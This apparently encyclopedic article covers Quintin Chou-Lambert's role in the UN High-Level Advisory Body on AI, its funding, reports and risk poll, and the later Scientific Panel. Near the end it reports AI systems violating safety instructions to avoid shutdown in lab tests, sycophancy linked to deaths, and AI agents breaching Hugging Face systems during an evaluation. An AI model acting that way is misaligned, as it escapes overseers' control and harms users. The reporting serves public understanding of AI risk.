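# Quintin Chou-Lambert and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

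## Chou-Lambert and the running of the Advisory Body

Quintin Chou-Lambert is a United Nations official who works on international cooperation over artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024 he worked in the office that hosted the secretariat of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres convened to recommend how countries should govern AI together. The experts deliberated and published two reports under their names. The secretariat's staff organised the meetings, research, drafting and funding.

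Quintin Chou-Lambert has a BA in Philosophy, Politics and Economics from Oxford and an MSc in Violence, Conflict and Development from the School of Oriental and African Studies in London, according to *Quintin Chou-Lambert*, an undated World Economic Forum profile. The profile lists more than 12 years of work in commercial strategy and at the UN, on cyber security, technology policy, analytics, evaluation and "executive direction". It gives no career dates or earlier employers, so the order of his career is unclear. It lists his post as Senior Programme Officer in the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Envoy's office). In 2025 he signed *Why international cooperation on AI governance is key to navigating AI's growth*, an article for a British business site, as AI Lead at that office's successor.

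### The office and the idea

Both the Envoy's office and the Advisory Body go back to the High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation of 2018–2019. *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* recounts that in June 2019 the panel suggested a UN technology envoy, who would spot emerging problems, coordinate the digital work of UN agencies and advise the Secretary-General. Guterres took up the suggestion in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which also contained the first proposal for an advisory body on AI.

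Amandeep Singh Gill, formerly India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, links these stages. He was executive director and co-lead of the 2018–2019 panel, became Envoy on Technology in June 2022, and later sat on the Advisory Body. His office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025, after a General Assembly decision the previous month. Neither the office's history nor Chou-Lambert's profile connects him with the panel or the Roadmap.

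The proposal changed a good deal between 2020 and 2023. In an early description on a page of the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, the future body would share best practices and exchange views on AI standards and compliance. The experts' eventual terms of reference, annexed to the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), went further. The members had less than a year to analyse options for governing AI internationally and, if they chose, to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency.

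### What the secretariat was to do

Under the same terms of reference, a "small secretariat" in the Envoy's office would support the members, and donors would pay for it outside the UN's regular budget. Part of the money came through the Digital Cooperation Fund, a pooled fund that opened in October 2023 and was administered by a UNDP office. The fund's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a project document that Gill signed on 21 November 2023, lists Chou-Lambert as the "focal point", the UN's term for a contact person, for the Envoy's office, which led the project. It also lists Sabine Becker-Thierry for the United Nations University, the UN's research institution, and Niels Guenther for UNOPS, the agency that handles project services.

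A focal point is the person a donor or partner organisation contacts first, and the role can carry a great deal of authority or rather little. The project team was to answer to the Envoy's office, with daily or weekly working-level meetings and a monthly meeting with Gill, but the document names no one as head of the secretariat. Research had a separate coordinator. The United Nations University's *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body* announced that Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a data scientist at the university, would organise research support for the members.

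The secretariat's staff were to prepare agendas, background materials and minutes for every meeting. They were to map existing AI governance efforts, summarise the literature, run forecasting exercises on AI risk and help draft both reports. They were also to handle publicity and outreach, including opinion articles, speeches, social media posts and consultations with other AI initiatives, and to link the experts' work to the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted in September 2024. Staff with these duties can shape what a panel of part-time experts signs, but it is hard to judge how far they did so here, because no public document separates the staff's drafting from the members'.

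The Envoy's office also had to clear all communications about the work of the Advisory Body or its secretariat, unless the partners agreed otherwise in writing, and the UN would own the materials the project produced. This sits a little awkwardly with the independence expected of the body's contributions, particularly since the head of the office was one of its members. The planners probably had a more mundane reason for the arrangement. They had listed the risk that outsiders would misrepresent the experts' work, and clear rules on who decides about communications were part of their answer.

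The clause is also part of an agreement between UN organisations, and it most naturally applies to their own staff. Members did speak for themselves. The UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of slides on the year's work, includes four opinion pieces that members published around the launch of the final report. It is not known whether the Envoy's office read them before publication.

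### The money

The first budget was $357,581 for the twelve months from 1 November 2023. Travel accounted for $254,976, or 71%, and most of that was for a single trip. UNOPS could draw up to $264,263, including overheads, to bring the members to New York for their meeting on 7 and 8 December, covering flights, visas, daily allowances and help finding hotels. The Envoy's office was to spend its share on consultants who would do research and help draft the interim report. The United Nations University received no money in this round.

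The project document gives the Envoy's share as $93,317 in the budget table but $63,317 in the log of approved payments. UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds*, the fund's certified accounts to the end of 2024, shows transfers of $93,317 to the Envoy's office by the end of 2023 and $180,000 to UNOPS.

The fund's accounts do not show what the Advisory Body cost in total. In 2024 the fund passed on a further $2.5 million to four UN organisations, but by then it was also paying for work on digital public infrastructure and a liaison presence in Geneva, and the accounts do not divide the transfers by project. Some support also did not pass through the fund. In the final report the members thank fourteen donors for money or help in kind: eleven national governments, the European Union, the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private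 philanthropic funder. None of the fourteen is a technology company. Four of them (the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the Francophonie) are not on the fund's list of contributors.

### What the planners thought could go wrong

The project document lists ten risks and rates only one as "very likely", that AI or its governance would develop faster than any global approach could. The planned response was to monitor closely and react quickly, which the job already required. The risk with the highest overall rating was damage to the UN's reputation if it accepted money from sources at odds with its values. For that, the planners relied on the UNDP office to vet unfamiliar funders. They also thought the project was likely to spend its money too slowly.

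Disagreement among the members was rated "possible", with major consequences. To prevent it, the Envoy's office and the United Nations University would supply impartial analysis and help with the "constructive framing of contentious dilemmas". This was the part of the staff's work closest to the substance of the discussions, since whoever frames a dilemma for 39 people from rival companies and governments has some influence over what they conclude.

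The members did agree in time. Agreement was easier because they issued the final report as a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point in it. A related worry was that the wider international processes would fail to converge, which the secretariat never controlled.

### Members, meetings and consultations

The UN opened a call for experts in August 2023, and governments could also nominate people. The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights helped run the selection, and the planners invited UN Women to assist. Guterres made the final choice, selecting about one nominee in fifty. *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025), the Digital Cooperation Fund's annual report for 2024, reports more than 1,800 nominations from 128 countries, while the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives over 2,000.

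The 39 members, 20 women and 19 men, came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* shows a wide range of interests. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company. Other members included Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, OpenAI's chief technology officer, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, a Pakistani digital rights campaigner, a Franciscan ethicist, professors from Beijing and Pretoria, and Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival.

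Some UN sources give the number of experts as 38, probably because they exclude Gill. The terms of reference provide for 38 members and a "member Secretary", and Gill is the only person on the list of 39 whose post was at the UN.

The experts first met online in late October 2023. They met in person three times: in New York on 7 and 8 December, in Geneva from 11 to 13 March 2024, and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. Between these sessions they held more than 40 working group meetings. The interim report came out in December 2023, at most about three weeks after the members first met in person. The final report followed on 19 September 2024. It missed the July date in the project document and the 31 August deadline in the terms of reference, but it met the deadline that mattered, the adoption of the Compact by heads of state three days later.

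Most of the consultation took place between the two reports, in two main forms. "Deep dives" were sessions with outside specialists on a single subject, such as education, agriculture or peace and security. The broader consultations ranged from briefings for governments to appearances at conferences organised by others. The UN has published several counts of both, including one in its library's summary of the final report, *Governing AI for humanity* (UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, 2024).

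| Source | Deep dives | Consultations | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Cooperation Fund, annual report for 2024 | 15+ | 40+ | 1,000+ |
| UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, slides, timeline | 18 | 50+ | 2,000+ |
| UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, slides, summary | 16 | 40+ | 2,000+ |
| UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, library summary | 18 | 50+ | 2,000+ |
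| UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, final report, annexes | 19 sessions on 15 subjects | more than 45 | no total |

Some of the difference between the totals may come from how the deep dives were counted. Agriculture and standards each had two and peace and security had three, so counting subjects gives 15 and counting sessions gives 19. The totals for people are harder to reconcile, since one is twice the other and no method is given for either. The list of consultations also mixes very different events, with one line each for the World Economic Forum in Davos, a G7 meeting in Italy, a visit to Silicon Valley, a trip to China by the Envoy's office and a workshop at the Royal Society. The library summary adds more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, which are perhaps the strongest evidence that outsiders could give their views in their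 own words.

### Targets and results

The project did well on most of the targets that the planners set in November 2023. They wanted three in-person meetings and four online ones. The experts met in person three times and, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund, held "frequent" online meetings. The planners wanted two reports, and the project produced two. They hoped for mentions in 20 media outlets, and according to the slides, more than 275 media pieces appeared around the launch. They also planned five campaigns or consultations, which was an undemanding target, since even the lowest later count is above 40.

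Other items are harder to assess. The planners meant to use meeting records to check that at least half of participants were women and that all five UN regional groups were present. The annual report describes the membership, which was balanced, but gives no attendance figures. It also does not mention the "cooperation framework" that the project was to develop and release. The plan also included a public portal with regularly updated risk assessments, whereas the final report contains the results of a single expert poll on risk, from May 2024.

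The larger gap is that the planners chose no indicator that measures the project's intended impact, which was stronger international cooperation on governing AI. The indicators count meetings, documents and mentions. The annual report nonetheless credits the project with strengthening cooperation. The fund's own secretariat produced that report, with Chou-Lambert as one of its two contacts, so that claim is a self-assessment by people close to the work.

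### Credit, and a later role

The Advisory Body's two reports give little credit to individual staff. The interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), identifies the secretariat at the front only by a shared e-mail address. The annexes to the final report list the members by name but describe the secretariat in one sentence. They credit the Envoy's office with running two expert surveys, without naming anyone. In their conclusion, the members thank "Secretariat personnel" for frank advice on what the UN can and cannot do, but that phrase covers the UN's central staff in general. Chou-Lambert does not appear in the annexes. His documented role in the Advisory Body is therefore the one in the project document, which lists him as the lead office's contact for a project that paid for travel, consultants and support to the secretariat. He may also have drafted text, chosen experts or steered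 the recommendations, but no public source shows that he did.

Chou-Lambert went from being the contact for one project to being a contact for the Digital Cooperation Fund, which financed it. In April 2025 he and Sebastian Frank were the contacts for the fund's secretariat. A year later, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), the fund's annual report for 2025, listed him first of three contacts, with Frank and Sofia Olofsson. Donors had committed $8.6 million to the fund by March 2026.

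Gill chaired the fund's steering committee, which allocates its money, and his office also ran several of the projects that received it. One of these, Global Cooperation on AI Governance, kept scientists and policymakers in touch during 2025 while governments negotiated the UN bodies that would follow the Advisory Body. The annual report does not name Chou-Lambert in connection with that project or give his job title. As far as public sources show, he has not changed post since.

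## What the two reports found and proposed

The Advisory Body published its two reports nine months apart, and the second is more cautious. The *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) described gaps in how the world governs AI and what international institutions might do about them, up to enforcing binding rules. The final report, published in September 2024, made seven concrete proposals, none of which involves enforcement.

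### The "governance deficit"

Both reports start from the claim that AI has a "global governance deficit." A few companies in even fewer countries develop the technology and collect most of the rewards, while the harms fall unevenly across the world. National laws apply only within each country's borders, and the members thought that in many jurisdictions AI companies in effect regulate themselves.

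The advisory body thought the world already had enough documents on AI governance. It compared nine existing efforts, including the EU's AI Act, China's interim rules for AI services and the US executive order on AI. Governance efforts had converged on words such as fairness, accountability and transparency, but governments had not agreed on how to put them into practice.

The members then offered five guiding principles for any new institution. AI should be governed inclusively and for everyone's benefit, and it should be governed in the public interest. AI governance should develop in step with data governance, including shared pools of data for public use. It should be universal and work through a network of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It should also be based on the UN Charter, human rights law and other commitments states have already made, such as the UN's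 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030.

The principles are easy to agree with, and the seven functions that follow them are more interesting. The United Nations' press release for the launch, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), called these functions the central piece of the report. The members ranked the functions by "institutional hardness", from studying AI to holding states and companies to rules, and estimated how long the tasks under each would take to set up.

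| Function | Estimated time to set up |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it will mean | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make different countries' rules work together, under a framework endorsed at the UN | 6–24 months |
| 3. Harmonise standards, safety and risk management | 12–24 months |
| 4. Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit | 12–24 months |
| 5. Share talent, computing power, data and models | 12–24 months |
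| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergencies | 36 months |
| 7. Secure compliance and accountability, possibly through binding norms | 24–36 months |

The sixth function included a collective emergency capacity with "off-switches", and the members wrote that they could not rule out an AI system escaping human control. They also wanted a "new organizational structure" for coordination and supervision, but declined to describe its form until they had settled what it should do.

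In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024), a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, welcomed the report's diagnosis but doubted its remedy. He found the principles abstract and some of the prose close to "management-consultant speak". His best objection is to interoperability, the aim of making different countries' rules fit together. If the problem is that a few companies and states hold too much power, it is not obvious why harmonised rules would help, since multinational companies most clearly benefit from predictable rules. He was also puzzled that the body's members had not considered competition law and never mentioned the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's main human rights office.

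The members addressed the last point in the final report by including the human rights office as a partner in standards work and a source of staff. They also reported that the principle on international law had drawn the strongest support in their consultations. They gave two replies on interoperability: small firms in developing countries had complained that inconsistent rules raise their costs, and without common rules, countries might compete for business by weakening their own. The second reply is better because the first is still about convenience for business. The members gave competition law much less attention, leaving it to national and regional authorities and suggesting it as a possible workshop topic. That is rather little for a group that began from the concentration of power.

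### The 118 countries

The final report divided the deficit in AI governance into three gaps. The representation gap is that many countries have no part in the main international initiatives on AI. The coordination gap is that these initiatives and the UN's own agencies do not reliably work together. The implementation gap is that commitments often lack the money, skills or follow-up to produce results.

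The main evidence for the first gap is a count of who had joined seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
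- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. The 118 include 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None are in the Western group, which includes Australia and the United States.

The first half of that result is less informative than it seems, because the seven countries are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and one of the seven documents is a G7 statement. No other country could have been party to all seven. Dropping the G7 statement would not change the count of 118 countries party to none, because every G7 member had also joined the other six initiatives. Another 44 countries were party to just one or two.

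The members left regional agreements out of the count, and they did not count a country as taking part just because the European Union or the African Union had joined an initiative. They also excluded the UN's own work, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. So the 118 countries were outside a set of selective groups, but they had taken part in some international discussions of AI.

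The members acknowledged in their notes that the seven initiatives are not always comparable and that some are open to new adherents. Participation also varies between meetings. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul one, and Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. Above all, the count measures endorsement, and a country can endorse a text it had little or no part in writing.

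Even so, small groups do exclude some countries. The members granted that such groups make sense at an early stage, when governments are still experimenting. They argued for wider membership partly on grounds of fairness and partly on grounds of effectiveness, since a ban on some dangerous kind of AI would be enforceable only if every country accepted it. This enforcement argument is a good one for universal membership when the aim is a ban, but it is weaker for the exchange of technical knowledge, where a small group can achieve a lot without everyone else.

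### Coordination and implementation

The evidence for the coordination gap comes mostly from inside the UN. The members listed 27 instruments from the UN and related organisations that may apply to AI. All were written for other subjects, such as trade or labour, and 23 are binding. They listed another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Each agency deals mainly with its own kind of ministry (UNESCO with education, the ITU with telecommunications), so no agency covers AI as a whole.

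The members' most striking figure on implementation is that developing countries host none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters. According to a footnote, however, most of those clusters lack the specialised chips used for advanced AI, so the list is only a rough proxy for who can train large models.

### The risk poll

At the members' request, the Envoy's office polled experts on AI risks between 13 and 25 May 2024. It invited people from its own and the members' contacts, including some who had attended the consultations, and added others by referral, particularly from regions that such surveys tend to miss. 348 people from 68 countries replied. They rated on a five-point scale how worried they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months, first overall and then in 14 areas.

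Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned, and 74% expected technical change to speed up. In the individual areas, the shares who were concerned or very concerned were highest for:

- damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation (78%)
- use of AI by states in armed conflict (75%)
- inequality arising from control over AI (74%)
- malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors (72%)

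At the bottom were unintended actions by autonomous systems and unintended interactions between AI systems, which worried fewer than half.

Autonomous systems ranked low, but the question covered only the period to November 2025, so someone who expected AI to escape human control in 2030 could still have answered "not concerned". Among those very concerned about unintended harms, one in six named agentic systems (AI that carries out tasks on its own) as a likely source of surprise by 2025.

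The members described the sample as strong and balanced. It is balanced by gender, with 191 men and 155 women, and half the respondents were nationals of countries outside the Western group. But 57% lived in Western-group countries, and Americans made up 21% of the sample and Chinese nationals 4%. Only 30 respondents came from Latin America and the Caribbean and 13 from Eastern Europe, too few to say much about either region. The members did not say how many people were invited, so the response rate is unknown. The UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence later called the poll the most comprehensive global exercise of its kind, which may be true, but the respondents were all people whom the organisers knew or could reach through acquaintances.

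The differences between groups may be more useful than the totals. Women were more worried than men in all 14 areas, most of all about human rights violations. Respondents from outside the Western group were more worried in most areas, with some of the widest gaps on inaccurate information in fields such as medicine and on unintended actions by autonomous systems. About a third of respondents had experience training or developing AI, and they were slightly less worried than the rest in most areas. The members concluded that the choice of experts affects which risks reach the agenda, and the poll results support this.

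A second survey, on the benefits of AI, had 121 respondents. About 46% thought AI was likely to bring major progress on the Sustainable Development Goals within three years in richer countries, and 21% expected the same in poorer ones. The survey closed on 21 August 2024, four weeks before the final report came out, so it is unlikely to have influenced the recommendations much.

### The scientific panel

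The first recommendation is for an independent international panel of scientists, unpaid and serving in a personal capacity. It would start with 30 to 50 members for three to five years, chosen from government nominees and people who nominated themselves, much as the Advisory Body had been. The panel would publish an annual report on what AI can do, its risks and the state of scientific agreement; quarterly digests on uses of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals; and special reports when a new risk or a gap in governance appeared. It would mostly gather and explain existing research, including work by the OECD and the international scientific report on AI safety that the UK had commissioned.

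The purpose is to narrow the knowledge gap between the companies that build advanced AI and everyone else. Governments would have a common set of facts to use in their debates, academics would have some encouragement to do research that companies do not fund, and the public would have information from a source that is not selling a product.

The US government had argued against such a panel in its feedback on the interim report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, could build on an existing body of evidence and agreement, but AI researchers disagree even about what counts as good evidence. In the American view, a panel's "consensus" would therefore just reflect the intuitions of whichever experts the UN picked.

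This is a serious objection, and the members' design answers about half of it. They wrote that no existing panel should be copied directly, and they asked for reports that identify where more research is needed as well as where scientists agree. A panel with that mandate can be useful without a consensus. But the choice of experts would still matter a lot, and the members said little about how to choose them beyond asking for balance by region, gender and discipline.

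The panel's mandate also includes no right to obtain information from companies. In the interim report, the members had wanted arrangements with companies for access to it, but the final report mentions information-sharing by companies only as a need. This is probably the largest weakness in the design, because the panel is meant to correct an imbalance of information.

### The policy dialogue

The second recommendation is a twice-yearly meeting on AI governance, held alongside existing UN meetings in New York, Geneva and cities in the global South. Governments and others would compare what had worked, try to make their rules more compatible and discuss the panel's reports. They could also voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed a state's ability to respond. One meeting each year might focus on opportunities and the other on risks.

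The members called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable", given how far states' interests diverge. They hoped instead for regular contact between governments that do not usually cooperate, so that each would know whom to call in a crisis.

The US government thought existing forums, such as the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to companies and civil society, would be enough. The advisory body's members also wanted to use those forums, but pointed out that the UN had no standing dialogue on AI governance that had a mandate and was open to every state.

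It is less clear how much say non-governmental groups would have. Kaye had asked for civil society, technical experts and academics to be accredited participants who could chair meetings. The members proposed that each session have one part on governments' national approaches and another for contributions from companies and civil society. Outside groups would be heard, but governments could still control the agenda and any conclusions.

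### The other five recommendations

| Recommendation | Purpose | Suggested outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI standards exchange | Help standards bodies agree on terms and find gaps | A register of definitions and standards; an annual summit |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two per region | Training for officials; online courses; fellowships; shared computing power and data |
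| Global fund for AI | Help countries that cannot get computing power, data or training in other ways | Shared computing for model training; testing tools; a library of models and data |
| Global AI data framework | Agree on principles for the data used to train AI | Common definitions; standards on where data comes from; model contracts |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other proposals and advise the Secretary-General | Regular reports to governments; a review of AI policies worldwide |

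The members proposed the standards exchange because the number of AI standards was growing rapidly. They counted three from the main international bodies in 2018 and 117 by June 2024, yet there was still no agreed definition of "fairness" or "safety". The US government wanted standards left to the existing bodies, and the members largely conceded this. Under their proposal, the UN would provide a place to compare standards but would not write new ones.

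The most expensive proposal was the fund, which the members estimated would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. They did not show how they arrived at this range, the top of which is less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. The US had asked them to examine existing funds first, and they looked at some, including a UN development fund whose digital stream had paid for a single project, worth $250,000. The new fund was meant to give poor countries a minimum level of computing power, enough, for instance, to train a modest model that could advise farmers in their own language. The members did not promise the kind of computing power that rich countries struggle to buy.

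The data framework does not answer Kaye's question about which principle should decide when privacy conflicts with the use of data for AI. The members proposed tools that can ease the conflict, such as data trusts, in which trustees control access on terms set by the people who contributed the data. But the framework would neither create new rights over data nor prescribe how existing ones apply internationally, so countries would still decide the hard cases under their own laws.

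The proposed AI office would be small, with some staff on loan from other UN agencies, and would deal only with civilian uses of AI. The members did not specify how it would relate to the Envoy's office, which already had a similar advisory role.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report, makes its firmest demands in a passage on security, outside its seven recommendations. It says that AI should not make decisions to kill, and it urges states to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, as the Secretary-General had asked.

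### Why the members did not propose an agency

The members had been invited in their terms of reference to design a new international agency for AI, but they decided not to recommend one for now. They concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Such powers would also need a treaty first. But some of the organisations they consulted had asked for an institution with "muscle and teeth".

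They also thought the usual comparison, to the International Atomic Energy Agency, was misleading. The agency helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully in exchange for guarantees that they will not build weapons with it. To the extent this works, it is because nuclear technology depends on specific materials that states mostly control, and because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive to build nor hard to hide. Civil aviation was no better a model, since regulators can separate civilian aircraft from military ones far more easily than they can separate civilian from military uses of general-purpose AI.

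The members would reconsider creating an agency if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They named three possible triggers: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

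The members recognised that AI moves quickly and governments that wait for clear evidence of a threat may respond too late. They proposed that the scientific panel commission research on this problem while the policy dialogue collected reports of incidents. But they did not say how to measure any of the three triggers or how to decide that one had been met, only that governments would decide whether to start a formal process. The panel and the dialogue would have no right to company data and would receive only voluntary reports of incidents, so they might well miss the signs they were supposed to watch for.

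At a Geneva briefing on 27 August 2024, before the final report was out, an Associated Press reporter asked how the UN could make sure that countries treated global standards as more than a guidebook (United Nations, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, 2024). Co-chair Carme Artigas cited the UN's long experience and its ability to bring everyone together. When Reuters asked whether the proposals would bind anyone, she replied that the members were independent advisers whose recommendations people could choose to adopt, and that the Secretary-General would decide what to put to governments. She said the members were only "saying who should meet to find the solution".

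## How two proposals became the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

When Artigas spoke in Geneva, governments were already negotiating over who should meet. On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, they adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement. In paragraph 56 of the Compact, they committed to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance, both within the UN.

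The Advisory Body's final report had come out three days earlier, too late to change the text of an agreement among 193 states. If the members influenced paragraph 56, they probably did so through their interim report and the secretariat's contact with the negotiators. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Compact as endorsing the two proposals, which is accurate in substance.

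The Compact left most of the details open. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks that settled them, and the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025.

### What governments kept and what they changed

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) closely follows the Advisory Body's design for the Scientific Panel.

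| | Advisory Body's proposal | General Assembly's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 30–50 | 40 |
| Term | 3–5 years | 3 years |
| Selection | From government nominees and people who nominate themselves | Open call; the Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints |
| Publications | Annual report, quarterly digests on development, special reports on new risks | Annual summary report, plus thematic briefs when the members think them necessary |
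| Right to company data | None | None |

The most important change is the General Assembly's role in appointments. Guterres had chosen the Advisory Body himself, whereas every government could vote on the Panel. The vote makes the Panel harder to dismiss as the Secretary-General's private project, but it also gives governments a chance to object to individual scientists.

Governments also barred UN employees from membership, so Gill, who had sat on the Advisory Body, could not have joined the Panel. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be published but does not require the UN to publish candidates' disclosures.

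The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its co-chairs present the annual report to the Global Dialogue and may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

Governments excluded military AI from the work of both bodies, and they tightened the exclusion during the talks. In the UN General Assembly draft of June 2025, the exclusion applied only to the resolution. By July the negotiators had extended it to the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept that wording. Neither body can therefore address the use of AI by states in armed conflict, which ranked second among experts' worries in the Advisory Body's poll.

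Governments cut back the Global Dialogue more than the Panel. The Advisory Body wanted two meetings a year, some of them in the global South. Governments agreed to one, which lasts at most two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, so delegations do not negotiate a text. The topics include safety, human rights, open-source models and making national rules compatible, but there is no specific provision for sharing information about AI incidents.

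Neither body received new money from the UN's regular budget. Guterres had to find staff "within existing resources and mandates", and governments invited states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. By July 2026 the Panel had four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. That is a narrow base for a body meant to be independent of governments and industry, though the short public list makes it easy to see who is paying.

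### The vote on the 40 experts

Guterres opened the call for candidates in October 2025 and announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a research organisation that follows UN negotiations. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates, of whom about one in 65 was selected. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Most members work at universities or research institutes, but some work for Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

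The United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The votes in favour came from a clear majority of the UN's 193 members, though 72 members did not take part.

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because its representative thought the Russian expert's links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, might be a conflict of interest. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

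The American position became more openly hostile in under six months. The United States let the August 2025 resolution pass without a vote, though that same morning it demanded a vote on another text and was the only country to vote against it. By 24 September it was speaking against global AI governance in the Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June a State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

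China voted for the Panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The bloc had accepted the August 2025 resolution but had warned that its "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up its priorities of capacity-building and a real say in how AI is governed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

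### What the Panel has published

The members first met on 3 March 2026. They elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before releasing a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva.

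The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and in laboratory tests some systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The panel also linked sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to reinforce what users already believe, to severe mental health incidents and some deaths.

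The Panel's members updated the Advisory Body's assessment of how AI is distributed. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The larger change from 2024 is the attention to AI agents. Unintended actions by autonomous systems had ranked near the bottom of the Advisory Body's poll, but two years later were among the Panel's main concerns.

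The report does not recommend policies. Bengio and Ressa thought recommendations would politicise the Panel's evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The members described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act.

In the online magazine article *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the report defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this omission into their policies. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so the problem is more one of framing than of substance. The objection is still fair, because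 definitions of AI tend to pass from one policy document to the next.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on a breach of systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents had carried out the breach while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had come together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory.

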